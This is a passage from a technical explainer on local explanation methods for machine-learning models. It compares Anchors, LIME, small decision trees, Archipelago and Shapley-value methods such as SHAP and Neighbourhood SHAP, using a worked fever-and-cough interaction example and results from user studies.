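But the additive model also gets the anchor "fever and cough", because one finding alone brings its output only to 40. The cut-off turns an additive risk into an AND, so the rule cannot show whether the findings interact in the underlying score. Tsang and colleagues similarly object that Anchors does not account for interactions when it selects features. The rule also depends on how common the findings are among the copies. If 96% of the copies had each finding, "fever" alone would pass the 0.95 threshold in the AND model, and the anchor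 would omit the cough.

The *Anchors* paper includes a user study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They saw explanations of a model's predictions, then predicted its behaviour on new cases or answered "I don't know". The table gives the results after one explanation. "Correct" is the percentage of attempted predictions that were right.

| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with anchors | Attempted with LIME | Attempted with anchors |
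|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Re-arrest after prison | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Questions about image 1 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Questions about image 2 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Anchors mainly helped the students recognise when they didn't know the answer. On the income task, students with LIME were right on roughly 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while students with anchors were right on 43% and wrong on none. The students were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. After a second explanation, though, precision on the income task was similar, at 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME.

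Anchors are least useful near the boundary between two classes, where almost any change to the input alters the prediction. For a man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, so it would apply to few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear explanation may work better in such cases.

### Small decision trees

Unlike a rule, a local decision tree keeps the numerical output. A tree with three leaves fits all four cases of the AND model by splitting on fever and then, among patients with a fever, on cough. Trees do worse on additive models. If ten findings each add a fixed amount and no two combinations give the same total, an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves, while a weighted sum needs only ten weights and an intercept.

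The usual way of growing a tree can also miss an interaction. In the model that returns 40 when exactly one finding is present, at q′ = 0.5, the average output is 20 with or without a fever, and the same holds for cough. Neither split reduces the error on its own, so an algorithm that requires an immediate improvement makes no splits.

The results in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fit this pattern. Decision trees beat the weighted sum on six of the eight datasets, raising R² from 0.30 to 0.89 for Californian house prices. On the other two they did much worse, with 0.56 against 0.89 for diabetes and 0.51 against 0.87 for house prices in Ames, Iowa. The paper's own method starts from a fitted tree, replaces its sharp splits with smooth ones and adjusts them all together. It had the best fit on every dataset except Ames, but its explanations varied more between runs. For handwritten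 digits, their average similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the weighted sum, on a scale where 1 means every run gives the same relative weights.

*LIMETREE* (2025) fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. In tests on images and tables, trees grown to about two thirds of their maximum depth matched the model more closely than LIME did. For an image with d patches, a tree with 2ᵈ leaves can give every combination of patches its own leaf and so match the model exactly. This doesn't work for measurements grouped into ranges, because the model's output can vary within a range.

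In a pilot study for the same paper, eight people looked at images containing three objects and answered questions about how one object's presence affected the model's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. But all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and the tree difficult or very difficult. With so few participants, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

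### How wide a neighbourhood, and whose credit?

None of these methods gives a principled way to set the neighbourhood's width. Tsang and colleagues recommend tuning it for each task, because a wide neighbourhood can produce groups too large to be informative. *LIMETREE* chose its kernel setting by experiment for each dataset. Picking the width with the best linear fit would not work, because with a very narrow kernel the linear surrogate fits the AND model almost perfectly but has misleading weights.

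The width can even determine how large an interaction appears. Mahé freezes LIME's weights first, so its term for the pair can only account for what those weights leave unexplained. For a patient with both findings in the AND model, an exact fit of that term gives 80(1 − q′)². This is 20 points at q′ = 0.5 and 72 at q′ = 0.05, although the second difference is 80 in both cases.

Two years after Mahé was published, Tsang and colleagues criticised its attributions as unidentifiable and proposed Archipelago, which does not use a surrogate. Archipelago detects interacting pairs from second differences, merges overlapping pairs into groups, and scores each group by how much the output changes when only that group's features take their actual values. In the AND model, fever and cough form one group with a score of 80 when the reference patient has neither.

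Detecting the group and scoring it should be separate steps because the second difference can have the wrong sign for an attribution. For example, "bad" and "awful" each make a review more negative, but their combined effect may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The second difference is then positive, even though the pair's contribution is negative.

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) also gives each group a single score. For one prediction of bicycle rentals, a method that scores every subset of the ten features produced 751 non-zero values. The paper's method found two interacting groups, one of season, humidity and temperature and the other of weekday and wind speed.

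A group score still leaves open how much of the credit belongs to each member. The product term doesn't settle this, because the coefficients of the single findings depend on which state counts as 0. If 1 means that a finding is present, the AND model is

80 · fever · cough

If 1 means that a finding is absent, the same model is

80 − 80 · no fever − 80 · no cough + 80 · no fever · no cough

Both equations give the right output for all four kinds of patient. Fever has no effect of its own in the first equation, but removing the fever lowers the output by 80 points in the second.

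## How does the Shapley value share out a joint effect?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published *A value for n-person games*, which proposed a way to calculate what taking part in a game is worth to each player. The players can cooperate, and v(S) is the amount that a coalition S can secure by itself. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a market for gloves. One player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. Neither player earns anything alone, and together they have one dollar to divide, so this is the AND model with money in place of risk.

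Shapley imagines the players arriving one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the value they add to the coalition already there, and their Shapley value is the average of what they receive over all the orders. In the glove market, whoever comes second completes the pair and receives the dollar. Each player comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50 cents.

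If a third player joins with another right glove, there are six possible orders of arrival. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in the four orders where at least one right glove is already there. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, just after the left glove, which happens in one order. The left glove is therefore worth about 67 cents and each right glove about 17. The right gloves are worth less because either can replace the other.

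### From players to features

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the value function v(S) as the earnings of each coalition S. Sarpong and Commey trace this idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications with contributions that sum to the difference between the prediction and the expected output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe another earlier method, which retrained the model on every subset of the features. They unified these methods with LIME and several others in a framework they named SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

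With d features there are d! possible orders. If P is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all the orders.

In the running example with background data, v is 20 with neither finding known, 40 with either one known and 80 with both. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first (from 20 to 40) and 40 points if it comes second (from 40 to 80), for an average of 30. The same calculation gives cough 30, and together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 80.

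The number of orders grows very quickly, but many of them repeat the same comparison. What fever adds depends on which features came before it, and the order in which they came makes no difference. One can therefore group the orders by coalition:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways but form only 1,024 coalitions.

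Feature i is equally likely to take any position in a random ordering of the d features, so each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/d. With three features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, the two coalitions with one member have 1/6 each, and the coalition with both other features has 1/3. Very small and very large coalitions have the most weight individually, because few coalitions share the total for their size.

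### What goes wrong with a single order

Lundberg and colleagues show the trouble with relying on one order instead of averaging over them all, even though any one order also produces contributions that add up to 60. They compare the AND model with the variant that adds 10 points for a cough, and so returns 10 for cough only and 90 for both findings.

In the second model the average output is 25. Knowing that the patient has a fever raises it to 45, knowing about the cough raises it to 50, and knowing both raises it to 90. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, as in the first model, so it still gets the average, 30. Cough adds 25 or 45, so it gets 35. The two shares add up to 65, the rise from 25 to 90.

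The model adds 10 points for a cough, but the cough's credit goes up by only 5. Half the background patients have a cough, so the average already includes the other 5 points.

Ando Saabas described a quicker method for decision trees in 2014. It follows the patient down the tree and gives each feature the change in the average output at the split on that feature. It therefore uses only one order of the features, the order of the splits. The tree for the first model splits on fever first, and the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. Cough matters more in the second model, and the tree splits on it first. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 points and fever gets 40.

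| Patient with both findings | Average | Prediction | Shapley: fever | Shapley: cough | Saabas: fever | Saabas: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (AND) | 20 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Second model (10 more for cough) | 25 | 90 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The Saabas method cuts the cough's credit from 40 to 25 in the second model, even though that model relies on cough more. It also wrongly ranks fever above cough there. The layout of the tree alone can cause such changes. If the first model's tree split on cough first but still returned the same output for every patient, the Saabas method would swap the credits for fever and cough.

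Lundberg and colleagues found the same fault in gain, a common way to rank features over a whole dataset by how much error their splits remove. Cough's share of the total gain falls from two thirds in their first tree to 44% in their second.

### The properties that single out the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by listing properties that an explanation ought to have and showing that no other explanation has them all. They consider only additive explanations, which have the form

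g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its actual value and 0 if it is absent. LIME's surrogate has this form too.

The first property, local accuracy, requires the attributions and the starting value φ₀, which is v with no features known, to add up to the prediction. LIME's surrogate for the AND model lacks this property, since it returned 60 for a patient whose prediction was 80. The second, missingness, requires a feature that is missing from the patient's record to get 0. It has no effect in the running example, where both findings are known. The third, consistency, requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as it did in the old one, its attribution must not go down. The Saabas method has the first two properties but not consistency.

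Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three properties. They rely on Young's theorem about games in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982). According to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the axioms in the 1953 paper were efficiency (the values add up to the total), symmetry (relabelling the players only relabels their values) and linearity (the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each). Young replaced linearity with strong monotonicity, the game-theory counterpart of consistency, and kept the other two.

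Linearity is still a useful consequence. If a model adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. The second fever-and-cough model is also a sum: the AND model plus 10 points for a cough. Fever and cough each get 30 from the AND model, and cough gets another 5 from the extra term, so the values are again 30 for fever and 35 for cough.

Young's theorem needs symmetry, which is missing from Lundberg and Lee's list. They say that consistency already implies it, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. The counterexample is a rule that credits the features in the same order for every model. If fever always comes first, it gets 20 points in both fever-and-cough models, while cough gets 40 in the first and 45 in the second.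 The credits add up to the right total, and cough's credit rises when its contributions rise, as consistency requires. But fever and cough play identical roles in the first model and get different amounts. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order changes from one tree to the next. Using the same order for every tree would make it consistent, but it still wouldn't produce Shapley values.

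Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by adding symmetry as a fourth property. If two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they must get the same credit. This property must be restricted to features that are present in the patient's record. Otherwise a present feature could be symmetric with a missing one and have to get 0 as well, and the attributions would no longer add up. Van Batenburg also finds an error in the formula printed with Lundberg and Lee's theorem. In one example with two present features and one missing, that formula's attributions sum to 1 instead of 2. The coalition formula above does not have this error.

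The corrected theorem assumes an additive explanation, with a number for each feature and none for the pair. A surrogate with a product term would describe the AND model exactly, and the theorem is no argument against such a surrogate because it covers only additive explanations. The theorem also assumes that the value function has been chosen. Lundberg and Lee state that the solution is unique for a given way of representing absent features. A different reference patient leads to different Shapley values, which are also unique for that reference.

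### Each dividend is split equally

The orders are a convenient way to calculate Shapley values, but they hide what happens to the joint effect. For that it helps to break the value function into pieces called dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a group of features T is the part of v(T) that none of its smaller subsets already supplies:

m(T) = v(T) − the sum of m(R) over all smaller subsets R of T

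The empty set counts as a subset, and its dividend is v with no features known. For the patient with both findings in the AND model,

- m(neither) = 20
- m(fever) = 40 − 20 = 20
- m(cough) = 40 − 20 = 20
- m(fever and cough) = 80 − 20 − 20 − 20 = 20

The last line equals 80 − 40 − 40 + 20, so a pair's dividend is the second difference computed from v. For larger groups, the formula sums the values of all the subsets with alternating signs.

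Suppose a value function has only one non-zero dividend, m(T). The value is 0 until every member of T has arrived, and m(T) from then on. In any order, the last member of T to arrive adds m(T), and every other feature adds nothing. Each member of T is the last of them to arrive in an equal share of the orders, so its average contribution is m(T) divided by the size of T.

Any value function is a sum of such pieces on top of v(∅), the value with no features known. What a feature adds to the whole is the sum of what it adds to each piece. The Shapley value is therefore

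φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all the groups T that contain feature i. Fever gets its own dividend of 20 and half of the pair's 20, which makes 30, and so does cough. In the second model the dividends are 20 for fever, 25 for cough and 20 for the pair, so fever gets 20 + 10 = 30 and cough gets 25 + 10 = 35.

The axioms lead to the same rule and show why the split is equal. In a game whose only dividend is m(T), the members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency, the shares add up to m(T), and players outside T get nothing because they never add anything. Sarpong and Commey give this argument as the core of Shapley's uniqueness proof, which uses linearity to extend it to sums of such games.

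Dividends can be negative. In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, each of the two possible pairs has a dividend of one dollar. All three players together can earn only one dollar, so the group of three has a dividend of minus one dollar. The left glove gets half of each pair's dividend and a third of the group's, which is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Each right glove gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

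Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, reach the rule from the side of the model. One can write any model as a sum of terms, each depending on some group of features, and the Shapley value gives each feature an equal share of every term it belongs to. There are many such sums for the same model, such as the two equations given earlier for the AND model. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of writing the model corresponds to a value function, so choosing the value function settles which sum to use. The background data in the running example correspond to

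20 + 40 · (fever − ½) + 40 · (cough − ½) + 80 · (fever − ½) · (cough − ½)

For a patient with both findings, each of the four terms is 20, and these terms are the dividends. They stay the same if 1 stands for the absence of a finding instead of its presence. Each bracket then changes sign, but so does the coefficient in front of a single bracket, and the two sign changes cancel where two brackets are multiplied.

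Suppose the model returns 80 only if all of p findings are present, and the reference patient has none of them. The only non-zero dividend is the 80 points for the whole group, so the rule gives each finding 80/p. With five findings this is 16 each, whereas LIME's weight was 5 when half the copies had each finding. A separate finding that always adds 10 points would therefore rank below all five, instead of above them as in LIME. But if ten findings were necessary, each would get 8, and the separate finding would rank first even though removing any one of the ten would take away all 80 points.

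### Is the equal split a fact about the model?

Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people share their view that 30 and 30 is the natural answer. They recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without selecting them for knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw the tree for the AND model and were told that a person with both a cough and a fever had gone from a prior risk of 20 to a risk of 80. They then divided the 60 points between the two findings, entering any numbers they liked. The equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, on which the tree splits first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

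This is evidence that the Saabas numbers don't match what people expect. It is much weaker evidence that the Shapley values do, because the two findings play identical roles in the AND model and any rule that treats them alike will split the points equally. For example, dividing the pair's dividend in proportion to what each finding adds by itself also gives 30 and 30 in the first model. In the second, this rule would give fever 20/45 of the pair's 20 points and cough 25/45, for totals of about 29 and 36, while the Shapley values are 30 and 35. The study did not include the second model, so nobody knows which answer the participants would have preferred.

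Consistency rules out the proportional split. Fever adds 20 or 40 points in both models, depending on the order in which the features are introduced, yet the proportional split would cut its credit from 30 to 29 because cough had become more important. This matters more for comparing the same feature across two models than for ranking the features within one prediction.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe how much freedom remains if the attributions only have to add up. One can give the orders any probabilities, or divide each dividend among its members in any proportions, and the total will still be right. If fever comes first with probability p, it gets 20p + 40(1 − p) points, which can be anything from 20 to 40, and cough gets the rest of the 60. The Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely or, equivalently, every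 dividend is split equally.

Sometimes there is a reason to prefer certain orders. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a proposal by Frye and others to choose the probabilities of the orders to reflect what is known about causes. For instance, if an infection caused the fever, one might want the infection to come before the fever in every order. Symmetry would then be the wrong requirement, because the causal difference between the two features would matter to the person asking, even if the features had identical effects on the output.

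Once the value function is fixed, the model and the patient determine the dividends. In the running example, these are 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for the two together. The last 20 arises only when both findings are included, and the model's outputs don't determine how to divide it between them. Splitting it equally is a convention, though a reasonable one when there is no ground for favouring either finding. Among players in a game, an equal split also has moral appeal, since a player who received less than an identical partner could complain of unfair treatment. That argument doesn't apply to features, and Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the traditional axioms do much to justify an explanation of a model. They regard adding up as the property that matters, because it ties the numbers to the prediction.

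They also argue that the choice of value function matters more than the sharing rule, and the fever-and-cough model supports this. Changing the probabilities of the orders can move fever's credit between 20 and 40. If the reference patient has neither finding, the pair's dividend is 80, and fever and cough get 40 each. If the reference patient has a fever but no cough, cough gets all 80 points and fever gets none. If the background patients come from the respiratory ward, where everyone coughs, fever gets 40 and cough gets 0. The pair's dividend is 0 in the last two cases, so the sharing rule can't change the result.

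## If Shapley values also come from a linear fit, how do they differ from LIME?

Lundberg and Lee proved in 2017 that Shapley values, which are defined as averages over orders of arrival, are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. The surrogate has the same additive form as the one LIME fits to altered copies of a patient's record. The two methods differ in how much weight they give each coalition and in where they allow the surrogate to deviate from the model.

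### The Shapley kernel

The regression has one data point for each coalition S. The inputs show which features are in S, and the output is v(S). There is no penalty on the coefficients. If S contains s of the d features, its weight is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For four features, this gives the following weights.

| Features in the coalition | Number of such coalitions | Weight of each |
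|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 |

LIME's kernel gives less weight to copies with more changed features. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a coalition that drops only one. Mid-sized coalitions get the least weight. With 15 features, a coalition of one has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate therefore has to be exactly right in both cases, which imposes two constraints:

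- φ₀ = v(no features)
- φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all features), which is the prediction

Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel and penalty as heuristic choices. By their theorem, a linear fit with these choices does not generally produce Shapley values.

The result has a precedent in game theory. Marichal and Mathonet credit Charnes and colleagues with showing that, for a suitable choice of weights, the Shapley value is the best additive approximation of a game among those that distribute the right total. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) defines Shapley values by the constrained fit. Its weights for four features are 1, 1/2 and 1, but only the ratios matter, so the solution is the same.

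### Solving the running example

With the background data, v is 20 with neither finding known, 40 with either one and 80 with both. The constraints fix the intercept at 20 and require the coefficients of fever and cough, a and b, to add up to 60. Each coalition of one finding has a weight of 1/2. The surrogate returns 20 + a for fever alone, where v is 40, so the gap is 20 − a. The fit minimises

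½(20 − a)² + ½(20 − b)²

Substituting b = 60 − a turns this into ½(20 − a)² + ½(a − 40)², which is smallest when a is halfway between 20 and 40. Fever and cough therefore each get 30. Fever adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so the regression gives the same result as averaging over the orders.

| Coalition | v(S) | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 20 | 20 |
| Fever | 40 | 50 |
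| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both findings | 80 | 80 |

Both explanations are additive, so neither can represent the interaction. The Shapley surrogate overestimates the prediction by 10 points when only one finding is known. It has no error for the patient herself, because the constraint makes the two coefficients add up to the full 60 points, including the 20 that arise only when both findings are known. LIME has no such constraint, so its error for that patient can include part of the joint effect.

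With only two features, the constraints do not change the coefficients. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same four values also gives 30 and 30, but its intercept is 15 and it returns 75 for the patient. With three features, the constraints can change the coefficients. Suppose the model returns 80 if three findings are all present and 0 otherwise, and the reference patient has none of them. An unconstrained fit that weights all eight coalitions equally gives each finding 20 points and returns 40 for the patient. The Shapley kernel also gives equal weights to the six coalitions between the empty and the full one, so the constraints alone raise each finding to 26.7 points.

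Constraining the fit makes the surrogate a worse approximation of the model. The squared errors over the eight coalitions add up to 3,200 for the unconstrained fit and about 10,700 for the Shapley fit. For a patient with two of the findings, the Shapley fit returns 53.3, while the model returns 0. Shapley values are therefore a poor surrogate for predicting the model's output for other patients.

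Adding product terms to the fit would remove these errors without changing the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the constrained fit can include any set of products and still give the Shapley values once each product's coefficient is split equally among its features. In the running example, the fit with a product has three coefficients of 20 each, which are the dividends.

### Rare findings and common ones

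The two methods can disagree by a factor of about ten for the same patient and model. Suppose each finding occurs independently in 5% of patients. The average prediction is then 0.2, and knowing that one finding is present raises it to 4. Fever adds 3.8 points if it is considered first and 76 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 39.9. LIME with a wide kernel gives fever a weight of only 4.

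Only one in twenty of LIME's copies has a cough that can combine with the fever. In the Shapley calculation, the patient's cough is added before the fever in half the orders, however rare coughs are. The next table extends the comparison to findings that nearly everyone has.

| Frequency of each finding | Average prediction | LIME weight of each (wide kernel) | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
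| 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 72.2 | 76 | 3.9 |

The columns move in opposite directions because the methods measure different things. LIME's weight for fever is its average effect among the copies, which is large when most copies have a cough. The Shapley values divide the gap between this patient's prediction and the average one. On a ward where 95% of patients have each finding, a prediction of 80 is only 7.8 points above average, so there is little to divide.

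### Each finding's share in larger interactions

The methods also diverge as the number of findings in an interaction grows. Suppose all p findings must be present for the model to return 80, and the reference patient has none. The table shows each finding's share of the 80 points. The LIME columns use the earlier wide-kernel results, where each finding's fraction of the total is 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ for Garreau and Mardaoui's images and about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for Mardaoui and Garreau's long texts.

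| Findings required | LIME, features kept with probability 0.5 | LIME for long texts | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 10% |

All three match for two findings, so an example with only fever and cough would make them look equivalent. For ten findings, the Shapley values still add up to 80 points, while the weights in the LIME columns add up to about 2% and 45% of that total.

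### One slope or the average of many

A construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen explains the pattern. Take a fixed reference patient, and keep each of the patient's features independently with some probability, replacing it with the reference value otherwise. The expected output, as a function of these probabilities, is the multilinear extension of v:

F(t₁, …, t_d) = Σ v(S) · (product of tᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − tᵢ for i not in S)

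The sum runs over all coalitions. F equals v at the corners, where every probability is 0 or 1. F is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed, which is why Owen's function is called multilinear.

In the AND model with a reference patient who has neither finding, the output is 80 when both findings are kept, so F = 80 · t_fever · t_cough. The slope of F with respect to fever is 80 · t_cough, which is how much the expected output would rise if the fever went from never kept to always kept.

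Marichal and Mathonet proved that when each feature is kept independently with some probability, the coefficients of the least-squares fit equal the slopes of F at those probabilities. LIME for tables meets this condition because its kernel only changes the probability from q to q′. Its weight for fever is therefore the slope at q′, which is 80q′.

The Shapley value averages the slope over all probabilities:

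φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (slope of F with respect to tᵢ at t₁ = … = t_d = t) dt

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this identity to explain predictions about molecules. For fever, the identity gives the average of 80t as t goes from 0 to 1, which is 40.

We can see why the identity holds by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If fever arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. On average, fever adds the slope at t, and t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

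When p findings are necessary, the slope is 80tᵖ⁻¹. At t = 0.5, the slope halves with each additional necessary finding, but its average over all t is 80/p. Most of that average comes from values of t near 1, where the patient's other findings are nearly always in place.

LIME's weights can also be larger than the Shapley values. Marichal and Mathonet use the example of a majority vote among three players. A medical version is a model that returns 80 if the patient has at least two of fever, cough and breathlessness, and 0 otherwise. Fever makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two is present, so its slope is 80 · 2t(1 − t). At t = 0.5, LIME gives each finding 40 points, for a total of 120. The slope averaged over t is 26.7, which is each finding's Shapley value, and the three Shapley values add up to 80.

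LIME for text falls in between because it varies the share t of words it keeps. For a long text with only a few relevant words and a wide kernel, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply that a word's weight is also an average of slopes, but each t counts in proportion to t(1 − t). Copies that keep almost every word, or almost none, provide little information about a particular word because it hardly varies among them. Averaging tᵖ⁻¹ in this way gives the 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) in the table.

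The same reasoning explains the odd shape of the Shapley kernel. Coalitions of size s have a total weight of (d − 1)/(s(d − s)), which is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), where t = s/d. This cancels the factor t(1 − t) that least squares introduces, so every t counts equally.

### Are Shapley values local?

A drawback of giving every t equal weight is that Shapley values depend partly on inputs that may have little in common with the patient. When t is small, most features take the reference patient's values. With 20 features, half of the weight in a Shapley value goes to comparisons in which at most nine of the other 19 features have the patient's own values.

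Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values do not depend on the neighbourhood of the input. They are unrelated to the model's gradient and do not approximate the model locally. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's Shapley value as its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A patient with an exactly average temperature therefore gets 0 for temperature, however steeply the predicted risk rises with it. Conversely, suppose a model adds 50 points to the predicted risk for any temperature above 38 °C, and temperature has no other effect. If half the background patients are above 38 °C, a patient at 40 °C gets 25 points for temperature, although a small change in temperature would not change the prediction.

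*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an interaction between two measurements. The paper's model returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ rises above 0. If both measurements follow a standard normal distribution, the Shapley value of x₁ is 3.75 everywhere above 0 and −3.75 everywhere below it, so its size is no greater near the jump, where one might expect x₁ to matter most. LIME's weight for x₁ was also constant on each side.

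LIME has its own locality problem, because its version for tables measures distance by counting the features that have changed range and ignores how far they have moved. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that for an input of (1, 1, 1), LIME can give more weight to the copy (1, 1, 10000), which changes one feature, than to (1, 2, 2), which changes two.

This kind of locality also lowers the weights of features that can substitute for each other. In another of their examples, the model returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. All three measurements are 1.001, and the reference values are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Changing only x₁ or only x₂ cannot make the output 0. LIME gives them weights of 0.03 and 0.02, compared with Shapley values of 0.09 each, even though a tiny fall in both would make the output 0.

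### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula and changing the value function, so that background patients who resemble the patient count for more. In their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, the value of a coalition is a weighted average:

v(S) = Σ kᵢ · f(x on S, xᵢ elsewhere) / Σ kᵢ, with kᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ²)

Here xᵢ is a background patient, and Dᵢ is the distance between xᵢ and x on the features outside S. The Shapley axioms still hold because they apply to any value function. The Shapley values now add up to the difference between the prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for similar patients. A very large σ gives the ordinary Shapley values.

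As σ shrinks, all the Neighbourhood SHAP values go to 0, because in the limit the method compares the patient only with people exactly like her, who have the same prediction. LIME's weights in the AND model instead rise to 80 for each finding. When the four combinations of findings are equally common, narrowing the kernel changes each method's results in the same way as making the findings more common. A kernel that raises the weighted frequency of each finding from 0.5 to 0.95 raises LIME's weights from 40 to 76 and lowers the Neighbourhood SHAP values from 30 to 3.9, as in the earlier table.

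The size of a Neighbourhood SHAP value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing σ. The researchers suggest dividing the values by their standard deviation or by the sum of their absolute values, and plotting them over a range of widths. The plot needs no additional model calls, since a new width changes only the weights on outputs already available.

Such plots can reveal a change of sign. For a model of daily bicycle rentals, the researchers explained the prediction for a day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, when the median was 0.50. The ordinary Shapley value for temperature was positive, but the Neighbourhood SHAP value was negative at small widths. Rentals generally rise with temperature, and the researchers conclude that this reverses on very hot days. In support, they report that the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 over all days and −0.08 over days within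 0.05 of that temperature. A correlation of −0.08 is weak support for a reversal, and it describes the data, not the model. Their second example, on Boston house prices, shows a clearer contrast. The correlation between a home's price and the share of "lower status" residents nearby (the dataset's own term) was −0.76 overall and 0.15 among areas with a similar share, and the attribution also changed from negative to positive.

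They also tested how well the explanations predicted a boosted-tree model's output for perturbed inputs on four datasets. Small widths did better in small neighbourhoods. This is to be expected, because the test defined a neighbourhood with the same type of kernel as the method. The advantage was smaller on datasets with more features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance meaningfully in many dimensions. Small widths also make the values noisier where data are sparse. As with LIME, the user has to choose a distance and a width. One suggestion is to set the width so that the closest 25% of observations have at most 75% of the weight.

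Smoothed SHAP, a variant, averages the ordinary Shapley values of similar people, still comparing each of them with the whole population. It suits measurements that are uncertain or vary during the day, such as body weight. For a 42-year-old whose income a model had badly underestimated, the ordinary values were positive for age and negative for education, but both signs flipped after averaging over similar people. The original explanation would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model treats such people.

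### When a local slope is the better answer

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prefer Neighbourhood SHAP to fitting a straight line to the model near the input. In their example with the jump at x₁ = 0, x₂ lowers the output when x₁ is between −0.4 and 0, but such a line gave x₂ a positive attribution there because the neighbourhood included points from the other side of the jump. They also argue that a simple surrogate should replace the model if it approximates the model well everywhere, and that its explanations are hard to trust if it isn't faithful. This leaves out the case that matters for a local explanation, where the surrogate is accurate only near the patient.

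A local slope is the right quantity for estimating how a small change in one feature would affect the prediction if the other features stayed the same. For example, a doctor might ask how much a patient's predicted risk would fall if her blood pressure were five points lower. The Shapley value for blood pressure doesn't measure this, because it compares the patient with the background population and averages over patients of other ages.

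The same applies to removing a single finding. In the AND model, removing the fever lowers the output by 80 points for the patient with both findings, although her Shapley value for fever is only 30 or 40. A narrow LIME kernel gets close to 80, but it is much simpler to run the model with and without the fever and subtract. One can also change a measurement by a few units and run the model again, provided the change is large enough. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a random forest, whose output is a sum of steps, has a gradient of zero, so a very small change will usually show no effect.

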